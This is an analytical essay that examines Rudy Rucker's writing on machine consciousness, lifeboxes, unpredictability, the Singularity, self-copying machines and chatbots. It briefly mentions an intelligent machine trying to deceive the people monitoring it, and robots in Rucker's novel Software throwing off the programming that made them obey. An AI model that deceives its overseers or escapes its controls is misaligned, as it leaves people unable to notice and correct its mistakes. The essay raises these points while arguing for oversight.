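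### What Gödel said

In "Web Mind", a set of online columns from 2000, Rucker treats the question of whether a program could be alive as no longer worth debating. He says Gödel "proved" that we can't explicitly describe a program as intelligent as ourselves but can set up a situation in which one evolves.

Gödel did not prove this. The remark behind the claim, which Rucker quotes in *Infinity and the Mind*, is much more cautious. Gödel said that the human mind can't mechanize all its mathematical intuitions. But "it remains possible" that a theorem-proving machine equal to those intuitions exists, and people might even discover it empirically. They could not prove that the machine matched their intuitions, or even that all its theorems about numbers were correct. Gödel was talking about mathematical ability, not intelligence in general, and only about what his results leave open. Rucker added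 the idea of evolution himself, drawing on von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines.

The other half of the claim fails too, because if a mind recipe works, its text is an explicit description of a program as intelligent as we are. People would have that description but would not understand the finished program. Rucker published this correction in 2005, but he reprinted "Web Mind" in 2012 with the old claim unchanged.

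Gödel also concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about whole numbers that the mind can never decide. Rucker found it hard to say how much this tells us, because "the human mind" might mean one person's mind or the combined knowledge of everyone who will ever live. The logician Hao Wang, who talked with Gödel at length, reported that Gödel favored the first alternative, which makes it awkward to cite him in support of machine minds.

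### Data instead of a clever program

Showing that a thinking program is logically possible doesn't explain how to create one. In 2007 Rucker still relied on simulated evolution. By 2009 he had conceded that this might take an exceedingly long time even on the best computers imaginable, and he hoped instead for a fairly simple model of how the brain works. He thought the best candidate was in *On Intelligence* (2004), by Jeff Hawkins and Sandra Blakeslee.

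A year later he doubted that such a simple model would turn up. "Search and Emergence", his 2010 answer to Edge's question about how the Internet was changing people's thinking, begins with the old dream of a global mind that could answer any question. People had expected it to require a breakthrough in artificial intelligence. Instead, Rucker says, ordinary people posted huge amounts of data for free, and search engines ranked it by tracking what users did. He admits he was wrong to be sure that trolls and zealots would ruin any encyclopedia written by its users.

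Rucker concludes that data matter more than algorithms, and that there will probably be no "incredibly concise aha-type AI programs" for emulating thought. With enough data, a computer network "can fake intelligence", and brains may be doing the same thing, searching a huge store for patterns. His main example is how he writes novels. He fills a document with speculations, overheard conversations and flashy phrases, then combs through it day after day, and scenes fairly reliably emerge. This describes his working method well, but it isn't much evidence about how brains work.

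In "New Futures in SF", a talk from the same year, he says that the only path toward AI at present is brute force, using faster computers and ever larger databases. He describes how people set up a neural network, train it, and "evolve it a little bit". He sounds disappointed, as he still wanted one clear insight that would do for machines what positional notation did for arithmetic.

This was a better forecast than most of what Rucker wrote about evolving robots. Developers build a language model by training a large neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, much of which ordinary people posted for free. They then train it further on examples, human judgments and problems with answers that a computer can check. But the model computes new text instead of searching its training text for an answer, although some products also give it a search engine.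 Algorithms mattered too, as most of these models use a network design called the transformer, which dates only from 2017.

"Fake" is also a poor word for systems that contribute to new results, as the language models inside AlphaEvolve do. It is an odd choice for Rucker, who had thought since 1977 that a machine with all our behavior would lack only existence. Applying the word to brains as well makes it much less insulting.

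### The player and the user

Rucker also had to deal with the feeling that people are self-aware in a way no machine could be. His fullest answer is "Games, Intelligence, Enlightenment", a short essay from 2001 based on *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Creatures that can simulate the world can plan, so evolution favors simulation, and Rucker thinks that consciousness follows almost automatically. He describes four stages:

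0. The creature is active in the world.
1. It perceives separate objects.
2. It simulates the world, and the simulation includes a token that stands for the creature.
3. It simulates itself observing that simulation.

The token at stage 2 corresponds to the "player" in a computer game, the figure that moves on the screen. Stage 3 adds the "user", who sits at the controls and watches. Stage 3 might arise because a creature does better if it realizes that the others around it are running simulations too. Rucker thinks a snail doesn't reach stage 1, and he isn't sure whether dogs reach stage 2.

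Once there is a user, there can be a designer who watches the user, and so on without end. Rucker, a set theorist, enjoys this regress because it brings infinity into the mind at the point where consciousness begins. But the regress doesn't separate people from machines. A program can express all of it in a few lines, with a rule that applies to its own output, and no person thinks through more than a few levels.

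The game analogy leaves out much of Damasio's theory. When Rucker summarized the same book in 2005, he gave the body a larger role. In that summary, the brain keeps a running image of the body and its sensations, and feelings are the brain's representations of how that image interacts with objects. Consciousness is the continual forming of such feelings. This version has no user at the controls, and to be conscious under it, a robot would also need something like a body whose condition mattered to it.

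In "Can Robots See God?" Rucker requires much less for consciousness. He says it "probably isn't that big a deal", because two facing mirrors already show an endlessly regressing self-awareness. But mirrors don't simulate anything or use their images to decide what to do, so they don't reach even the first stage in his 2001 account.

### Everything is a computation

A program that models itself might still have no inner experience, and Rucker felt strongly that he had some. He wanted to keep both this feeling and the idea that the brain is a computer, so he combined the doctrines of universal automatism and panpsychism.

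Rucker uses the term "universal automatism" for the view that everything, including the mind, is a computation. He was inspired by Fredkin and Wolfram. He defines a computation as any process that obeys finitely describable rules. It doesn't have to find an answer or stop, so the weather, a person's moods and the stock market can all count. He pictures a swarm of computations made of smaller ones, with no need for a single master program.

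Such a broad definition makes the doctrine easier to believe but less informative, because the doctrine then claims only that nature follows finite rules. In that sense, a falling stone computes as much as a laptop does. Rucker also thinks that the rules leave nothing to chance. Quantum mechanics, as usually interpreted, does involve chance, so he predicts that a deterministic theory will replace it.

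Rucker acknowledges the obvious objection that consciousness doesn't feel like a computation. He treats it as the antithesis to his thesis that everything is a computation, in the style of the philosopher Hegel, his great-great-great-grandfather. His synthesis is that natural computations are "gnarly", meaning structured but unpredictable, and he thinks this gives them the richness of conscious life. He noticed that his moods kept changing even when he behaved well and thought nice, correct thoughts, as one would expect of a process with no shortcut to its outcome.

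Gnarl may explain why people can't predict their own thoughts, but it doesn't explain why they feel anything, since a turbulent stream is just as unpredictable. Rucker responded by accepting that the stream has a mind too.

### Minds for rocks

In 2006, Rucker answered Edge's question "What is your dangerous idea?" with panpsychism, the view that every object has some form of mind or inner experience. He grants that the brain is a deterministic computation that any universal computer could emulate, but he insists that this leaves something out, the "raw sensation of existence". He reconciles the two claims by attributing this sensation not only to people and other living things but also to stars, chairs and flakes of skin.

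"Everything Is Alive", a paper he wrote in 2009 from a talk in Kyoto, turns this into an argument:

1. Every physical thing is a computation.
2. Every physical thing is in fact a gnarly computation.
3. Every naturally occurring gnarly computation is universal, which is his version of a principle of Wolfram's.
4. Consciousness is universal computation plus self-reflection.
5. Any complex system can be regarded as having self-reflection.
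6. Therefore every physical thing is conscious.

A rock qualifies at the second step because its atoms behave like a vast number of balls joined by springs, which Rucker says move chaotically. Balls joined by ideal springs don't move chaotically, because their motion is a combination of regular vibrations. Chaos needs more complicated forces, which real atoms do have. For the third step, Rucker has to assume that no computation in nature is complex without being universal. He notes that Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed computations of this kind in 1956.

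The fifth step is the weakest. Rucker says that mathematical techniques can give any universal system a description of itself. But this means only that such a system could run a self-reflecting program. Similarly, a desktop computer that could run a chess program isn't necessarily playing chess. Even if a rock were a universal computer, it would be conscious by Rucker's own definition only if its atoms were carrying out a computation about the rock.

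Rucker then argues in three further steps that everything is alive. This part of the argument requires every object to have a memory. He first suggests uncurling a hidden dimension of space so that atoms can make marks on it, then offers a less fanciful version in which an object's past survives in its connections with the rest of the universe. He calls the paper "in some sense a flight of fancy", but says he really does believe its conclusion "when I remember to", because it makes the world cozier.

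Rucker himself raises the main objection to panpsychism, which is that if mind is the same thing as universal computation, chaotic motion or some quantum event, then physics already describes it and calling it a mind adds nothing. He answers that empathy can confirm the idea from experience. He is sure of his own mind, comes to believe in other people's through contact with them, and with a bit of effort can see the objects in a room "glowing with inner light". He finds the sensation pleasant and feels less lonely.

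People also feel for stuffed animals and cartoon characters, so empathy is a poor detector of minds. Another person's speech, behavior and similar brain give us further evidence of a mind, but a rock has none of these. As a decisive test, Rucker proposes becoming telepathic, perhaps through quantum entanglement, and making contact with a rock. According to standard quantum theory, entanglement alone can't carry a message.

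In the same piece he suggests a better answer, that mind may be "matter experienced from the inside", but he doesn't develop it. Some philosophers defend panpsychism this way, arguing that physics describes how things behave and leaves open what they are in themselves, so panpsychism isn't supposed to add anything to physics. It still has to explain how the many small minds in a brain make up one large one. Rucker says that a person's mind is also a hive mind of cells and particles, but he doesn't explain how the hive comes to have a single point of view.

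In *Infinity and the Mind*, Rucker had already written that a robot is conscious both before and after its behavior evolves to our level, and that a rock and a piece of paper are conscious too. In "Can Robots See God?", he sees no reason why machines couldn't enter exceptional states as well if mystical experience is brain chemistry. He prefers to think that it is a real union with a higher mind, in which case any physical object must be equally capable of it.

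This view gives robots minds without giving them anything that a rock lacks. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine understands a question, or has a model of itself, still has to examine its program and behavior. The view also doesn't settle how to treat robots. In a 2007 essay, Rucker suggests that a conscious log might not mind being burned. Animals fear death because species whose members don't care about survival die out, and logs have no such history. By the same reasoning, the robots he wanted to breed through competition would be much more likely than a log to care about surviving.

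## What future did Rucker expect for people and intelligent machines, and what risks did he see?

Rucker expected people to leave behind talking copies of themselves, and he expected computers to become intelligent without turning against people. He was calm about this partly because he thought nobody can predict or control a complicated system, though many people would see that as a reason to worry.

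### The lifebox

Rucker calls the talking copy a lifebox. He thinks he coined the word in his 1986 story "Soft Death", according to *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* (2024). In the story, a company that sells immortality gives a customer a device the size of a cigarette pack and tells him to talk to it. When the customer mentions that his mother used to vacuum during the Saturday cartoons, the device says it will come back to the vacuum cleaner and asks what he liked best about Bugs Bunny.

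In "Lifebox Immortality" (2009), Rucker explains how a real lifebox might work. The software asks its owner for stories and follows up on them. The owner links some of the stories, and the software links others by inferring connections from the flow of the conversation and by matching words. Rucker doesn't expect the lifebox to reason. When a grandchild later asks a question, it searches for trigger words and answers with a story. It also keeps a record of its visitors so that it doesn't tell anyone the same story twice by accident.

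The links matter because he thinks they hold a person's "sensibility", the way that person jumps from one thought to the next. In "Web Mind" he gives the example of a soda that reminds him of tap-dancing, because he pictures the Rockettes at Radio City Music Hall while he drinks a Pepsi. He was never there, but his friend Niles went and described it so well that Rucker felt he had seen it. To explain the link, he also has to explain Niles, and every link leads to more links in this way.

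This made him think that the Web and the mind are similar fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole. If looking *P* times as closely at a regular fractal shows *Q* times as many pieces, its dimension is log *Q* / log *P*. The Koch curve, a line with bumps on its bumps, shows four times as many pieces at three times the magnification, so its dimension is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. Rucker suggests that the Web and the mind have similar dimensions, but he measures neither, and the formula needs a scale of distance that a network of associations doesn't have. His practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the formula, was that clicking "Peter Bruegel" should offer detours to painters, the Netherlands or the sixteenth century before the page opened.

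He also answers the objection that a website is static, while a mind keeps changing and reacting. He says the site should "browse itself", with a search engine in the background that keeps bringing up new associations. Once the content and links were in place, he says, writing the software "wouldn't actually be that hard". This would keep the site active, but a mind also changes its links as it learns, and Rucker's reply doesn't cover that.

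Rucker gave different forecasts for when lifeboxes would arrive. In "Lifebox Immortality" he expected great numbers of people to have them in "not too many years". In "Everything Is Alive", from the same year, he expected a much more ambitious version, which would fully emulate a person's behavior, within "a century or two".

He thought that might require copying the brain. In "Web Mind" he imagines months of storytelling followed by brain scans, or by slicing up the brain and running it through a blender to find out what chemicals were in it. By 2009 he doubted that such technology would ever exist, because a brain stores information in the shapes of its cells, its chemical balances and its passing electrical currents. He suggested using another person's living brain instead. Someone who studies your memories and links closely enough could think like you for a while, as he felt he could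 with Jack Kerouac. This may preserve a style of thinking, but it's a weak kind of immortality because someone else is doing the thinking.

### What language models added

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built something close to a lifebox for each of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours and asked follow-up questions. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model and told it to answer a social survey as that person would. Because people's own answers vary, the researchers had them take the survey twice, two weeks apart. The copies matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own. Copies given only basic facts, such as age and political views, scored about 71 percent.

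Two hours is far less than the months Rucker had allowed. But much of the score came from knowing what sort of person was answering. The survey also tested opinions rather than whether the copy tells a story as its owner would, which a grandchild would notice.

Rucker's own lifebox, which he put online around 2010, is only a search box for his website. In *The Roaring Twenties* (2023), a conversation between Rucker and his old Autodesk colleague John Walker, Walker says he made a better one in under an hour. He attached one of his books to ChatGPT, wrote a paragraph of instructions, and had a chatbot that answered questions about the book. The software supplies text from the book along with each question. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same, though Walker thought they changed. Walker's chatbot is very nearly Rucker's design, a store of one person's words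 with a program in front of it. Rucker had called that program "a little extra software", but making it work well took an enormous neural network.

In June 2026, Rucker (2026) told the interviewer David Gill that he had predicted "something akin to the large language model thing". A language model only partly resembles a lifebox, because it learns from the writing of millions of people, while a lifebox is supposed to sound like one particular person.

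He no longer thinks a lifebox is enough. In his novel *Juicy Ghosts*, companies store people's lifeboxes in the cloud, and each lifebox needs a living body, perhaps a clone or an animal, to be fully lifelike. In *Shirley Interview* (2023), a conversation with the writer John Shirley, he says personality also comes from the body's senses, hungers and fears. In 2009, he imagined sending his lifebox to give talks in his place and worried that audiences might come to prefer it to his "creaky and aging self".

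### A mind made of people

In "Web Mind", Rucker also asks whether the whole Web might become conscious. He sees no reason why such a mind should have sinister plans, as it usually does in science fiction. He says computers already dominate the Earth, so there is "no power to seize". He also argues that people are the cells of this mind, because they keep feeding it data, and nobody takes over their own body by killing all its cells.

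The analogy with cells is reassuring only while the machines need us. A network that could run its own power stations, chip factories and repairs would no longer depend on people, just as farms stopped depending on horses once they had tractors. Even a body that needs its cells kills and replaces billions of them every day. Rucker notices part of this problem. He says that we want more muscle and less fat, and that the Web mind might also favor some cells over others. In his mild examples, spammers lose their accounts and pages in outdated code lose their visitors.

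His fiction is less reassuring. In *Software*, Cobb Anderson's robots throw off the programming that made them obey people, and the authorities try Anderson for treason. On the moon, the biggest computers then try to absorb the smaller robots as cells in a greater mind, and the smaller robots go to war to prevent it.

### Why prediction has limits

Rucker took much of his thinking about prediction from Wolfram. According to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. If so, a leaf fluttering outside a window is as rich a computation as the brain of the person watching it. Rucker found this soothing, but in "Adventures in Gnarly Computation" (2005) he argued for a weaker claim, which he called the Principle of Computational Unpredictability. Under this principle, most naturally occurring complex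 computations have no shortcut, so you have to run them to see what they do, as he had found with cellular automata.

Some cellular automata do have shortcuts. In Rule 90, the new value of a cell is

left XOR right

so a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   101
  10001
 1010101
100000001
```

Counting the starting row as 0, every second cell of row *t* is 1 if the corresponding binomial coefficient is odd and 0 if it is even. The cells between these are always 0. The coefficients for row 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so only the end cells of that row are 1.

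The coefficient "*t* choose *k*" is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in *k* is also 1 in *t*, so we can tell whether it is odd without calculating it. For instance, 5 is 101 in binary and 1 is 001, so "5 choose 1" is odd. "5 choose 2" is even because 2 is 010 and 5 has a 0 in the middle place. A million has twenty binary digits, so finding any cell in row one million takes about twenty comparisons, while running the rule to get there takes about a trillion cell updates.

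Rule 30 looks only slightly more complicated, but nobody knows a shortcut like this for its middle column, and nobody has won Wolfram's prize for proving that there isn't one. The absence of a shortcut is therefore still a conjecture even for this favorite example of unpredictability, and Rucker's principle extends that conjecture to most of nature.

In "The World is Unpredictable" (2011), Rucker writes, "Every aspect of the world is fundamentally unpredictable", and says computer scientists proved this long ago. "Every aspect" can't be right, because astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. He argues by counting that there aren't enough shortcuts to go around, but he doesn't give the details. In the standard version of the argument, there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than those strings. So fewer than one string in a thousand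 can be produced by a program that much shorter than itself.

This proves that most patterns have no short description, but they could still have a fast one. Rucker's own oak tree has a short description but takes decades to grow, while his random letters have no short description but can be produced quickly. Also, a fact about most possible patterns might not hold for the ones that occur in nature.

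His second argument is that if you could predict your own actions, you could deliberately do something else. This rules out a prediction that you always hear in time and are free to defy, but not one that somebody else makes and keeps secret.

### An incompleteness theorem for nature

Since graduate school, Rucker had wanted a version of Gödel's theorem that applied to the physical world. He thought he had found one in "An Incompleteness Theorem for the Natural World" (2012), which he says he meant "in complete earnest", unlike his proof that everything is alive. The argument has three steps:

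1. Natural processes are computations.
2. Most complex ones have an unsolvable halting problem. This means that no single method can decide, for every starting state, whether the process will ever reach some target state. Rucker calls this the Halting Problem Hypothesis.
3. Therefore any correct scientific theory with mechanical rules of proof leaves some statements about these processes undecided.

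The third step follows from work by Alan Turing. Suppose a theory could prove or disprove every statement of the form "from this start, the process reaches the target". A computer could then list the theory's proofs until it found one of the statement or its negation. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible by the second step.

One of Rucker's examples of a statement that might be undecidable is "No cow's spots will ever spell out your first name in big puffy letters". A single cow with such spots would prove the statement false, so it can be undecidable only if it is true, since no single observation could confirm it.

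The logic is sound, but the second step is an assumption, as the label "hypothesis" indicates. The hypothesis is weaker than Wolfram's principle, so it could be true even if many complex processes can't carry out every computation. The argument also requires processes that can run forever through infinitely many states. A process with a finite number of states must eventually repeat, so enough computing would settle what it does. Rucker recognizes the difficulty with finite time and leaves the details to "other investigators".

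### Control without prediction

Rucker drew a practical conclusion from this: "We can't predict and we can't control." He found it liberating. But a thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without predicting the eddies in the air. An engineer can also limit what a program is able to do, for example by blocking every payment above a hundred dollars, and the limit holds even if nobody understands the rest of the program. Turing's result means that no single method can check every program, but programmers can still choose to build programs they know how to check.

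Unpredictability limits testing. If the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it, a thousand good results don't guarantee the next one, so somebody has to keep watching it and be able to stop it. People also have to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. This is harder with an intelligent machine than with a room controlled by a thermostat, because the machine might try to deceive the people watching it.

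### The Singularity

In 1993 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that machines as intelligent as people could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called the resulting explosion of intelligence the Singularity. Rucker thought Vinge's analysis was sober but that belief in it had become something of a cult. In "The Great Awakening" (2007) he repeats a joke among science fiction writers that the Singularity is "the Rapture for geeks". In a 2010 talk he calls it stale and driven by the media. This is a fair complaint about the Singularity as a plot device, but it doesn't address Vinge's argument.

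His aside from 2005 comes closer. He suggests that the chain of ever better machines might end in something like "a wind-riffled pond, a campfire, or a fly buzzing around your backyard", because nature already computes as fast as anything can. The same essay contains a good reply, in which Rucker imagines using wine as a computer by pouring it back and forth between two glasses. The wine does plenty of computing, but nobody knows how to put a question about the stock market into it or get an answer out. Vinge's machines would be dangerous or useful because they could design things, and the amount of computation in a pond is a poor guide to what a machine could do with much less.

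In 2023 Rucker gave Shirley a new reason for doubt, saying that smart machines "might not want to design better AIs" because there is more to life than intelligence. But what they want may not matter, since companies can assign them the work. Google's AlphaEvolve has already sped up part of the training of the company's own language models.

Walker was much more willing to forecast. In 2017 he assumed that computing power would keep doubling every two years, a 32-fold increase over a decade. He expected this power alone to solve many problems in the 2020s that people had thought only humans could solve, and he wrote that artificial general intelligence "may be our final invention". When Walker went over this with him in December 2023, Rucker praised the speech and said he would still like to believe in the Muse, human empathy and full-body feelings. Rucker also argued that writers have an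 edge because a novel has no shortcut and they spend years computing it. But a language model doesn't need a shortcut, because it also writes a novel step by step and takes each step much faster.

### Things that copy themselves

Rucker was more suspicious of very small machines. In November 1991 he interviewed Eric Drexler, who more or less founded nanotechnology, the attempt to build things atom by atom. Rucker asked about "gray goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines might turn the whole planet into more of themselves. Drexler said he had overemphasized it in his 1986 book. He thought such machines would be hard to make and that hardly anyone would have a reason to make them, whereas people had obvious reasons to build new weapons.

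Then Rucker asked about machines that would clean out people's arteries. He had worked in the software business and knew that nobody ever completely debugs a program, so he couldn't imagine injecting himself with machines "designed by hackers on a deadline". Drexler agreed that this would be one of the last uses to arrive.

By 2007 Rucker had decided that the real nanotechnology would be synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. In "A Note on Synthetic Biology", written for *Newsweek*, he looks forward to pet dinosaurs and houses that grow from seeds. He guesses that no artificial organism could eat everything on Earth, because every plant, animal and microbe already "aspires to world domination" and bacteria have had billions of years of practice. He compares the artificial organisms to germ-sized MIT nerds who go looking for trouble in an alley and meet the locals.

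Competition probably would stop most escaped organisms, which tend to be weaker than wild ones. But native species have adapted only to rivals they have encountered. An Asian fungus killed billions of American chestnut trees in the early twentieth century because the trees had little resistance to it. Engineers could also make something that no living thing has ever encountered. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Such bacteria could be catastrophic without eating everything. When Rucker reused his argument in "The Great Awakening", he added that Mother Nature might win without the human race surviving.

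In the same essay, Rucker imagines a helpful swarm of tiny machines called orphids. They cover the Earth, stop multiplying once there are one or two per square millimeter, and destroy any harmful machines they meet. Rucker says they have something like a conscience. By the logic of his own artificial life programs, a conscience like this wouldn't last. If one orphid miscopied the instruction to stop multiplying, its descendants would outnumber the rest, unless the others destroyed them first.

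Orphids would also let everyone see everything. Rucker thinks violent criminals could no longer get away with their crimes, except those with overwhelming force, such as armed governments. He dreams that a public with this power would see no need for such governments. He admits that privacy would disappear, but assumes everyone could see the same things. If a government controlled the network, it could watch its opponents and hide itself. In other respects, he expects people to stay much as Bruegel painted them, with the same seven deadly sins and a few people at the top who own most of the good things.

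### His verdict on chatbots

Rucker told Shirley in May 2023 that ChatGPT's prose was "obvious, cheesy, and even lamentable". He said of a bot matching his own fiction, "Not happening soon." *ChatGPT Writing* (2024) says he "finally" tried ChatGPT 4.0 in January 2024, so he apparently made these judgments before he had used it much. In the Shirley interview he also repeated the claim that Gödel's theorem makes it impossible to write a humanlike program from the ground up, although he had published a correction to it in 2005.

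He was most curious about temperature, a setting that controls how readily a language model picks less likely words. Suppose the model gives one word an 80 percent chance and another 20 percent. At a temperature of 1 it uses those odds. At 0.5 they become about 94 to 6, and at 2 about 67 to 33. At 0 it always picks the more likely word. Rucker hoped to find wit at some setting above the dull low end. Walker asked ChatGPT for the meaning of life at six temperatures. The answers went from platitudes at 0 to gibberish at 2, and the ones in between were no wittier. Rucker concluded, "Genius isn't just a matter of dialing up a single linear parameter". This is also a problem for gnarl as a guide to quality, since a text can fall between order and randomness and still be bad.

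When Shirley asked whether people were right to fear the new AI, Rucker answered, "Fear of what?" He said the Web already had hoaxes and scams. He thought that if a bot could do part of your job, it would probably be the part you disliked, and that a store clerk could still earn a living by being good company for the customers. He didn't explain why the store would pay for that. He didn't mention his old distrust of machines that hackers designed on a deadline either, although AI companies also race to release programs that nobody has completely debugged.
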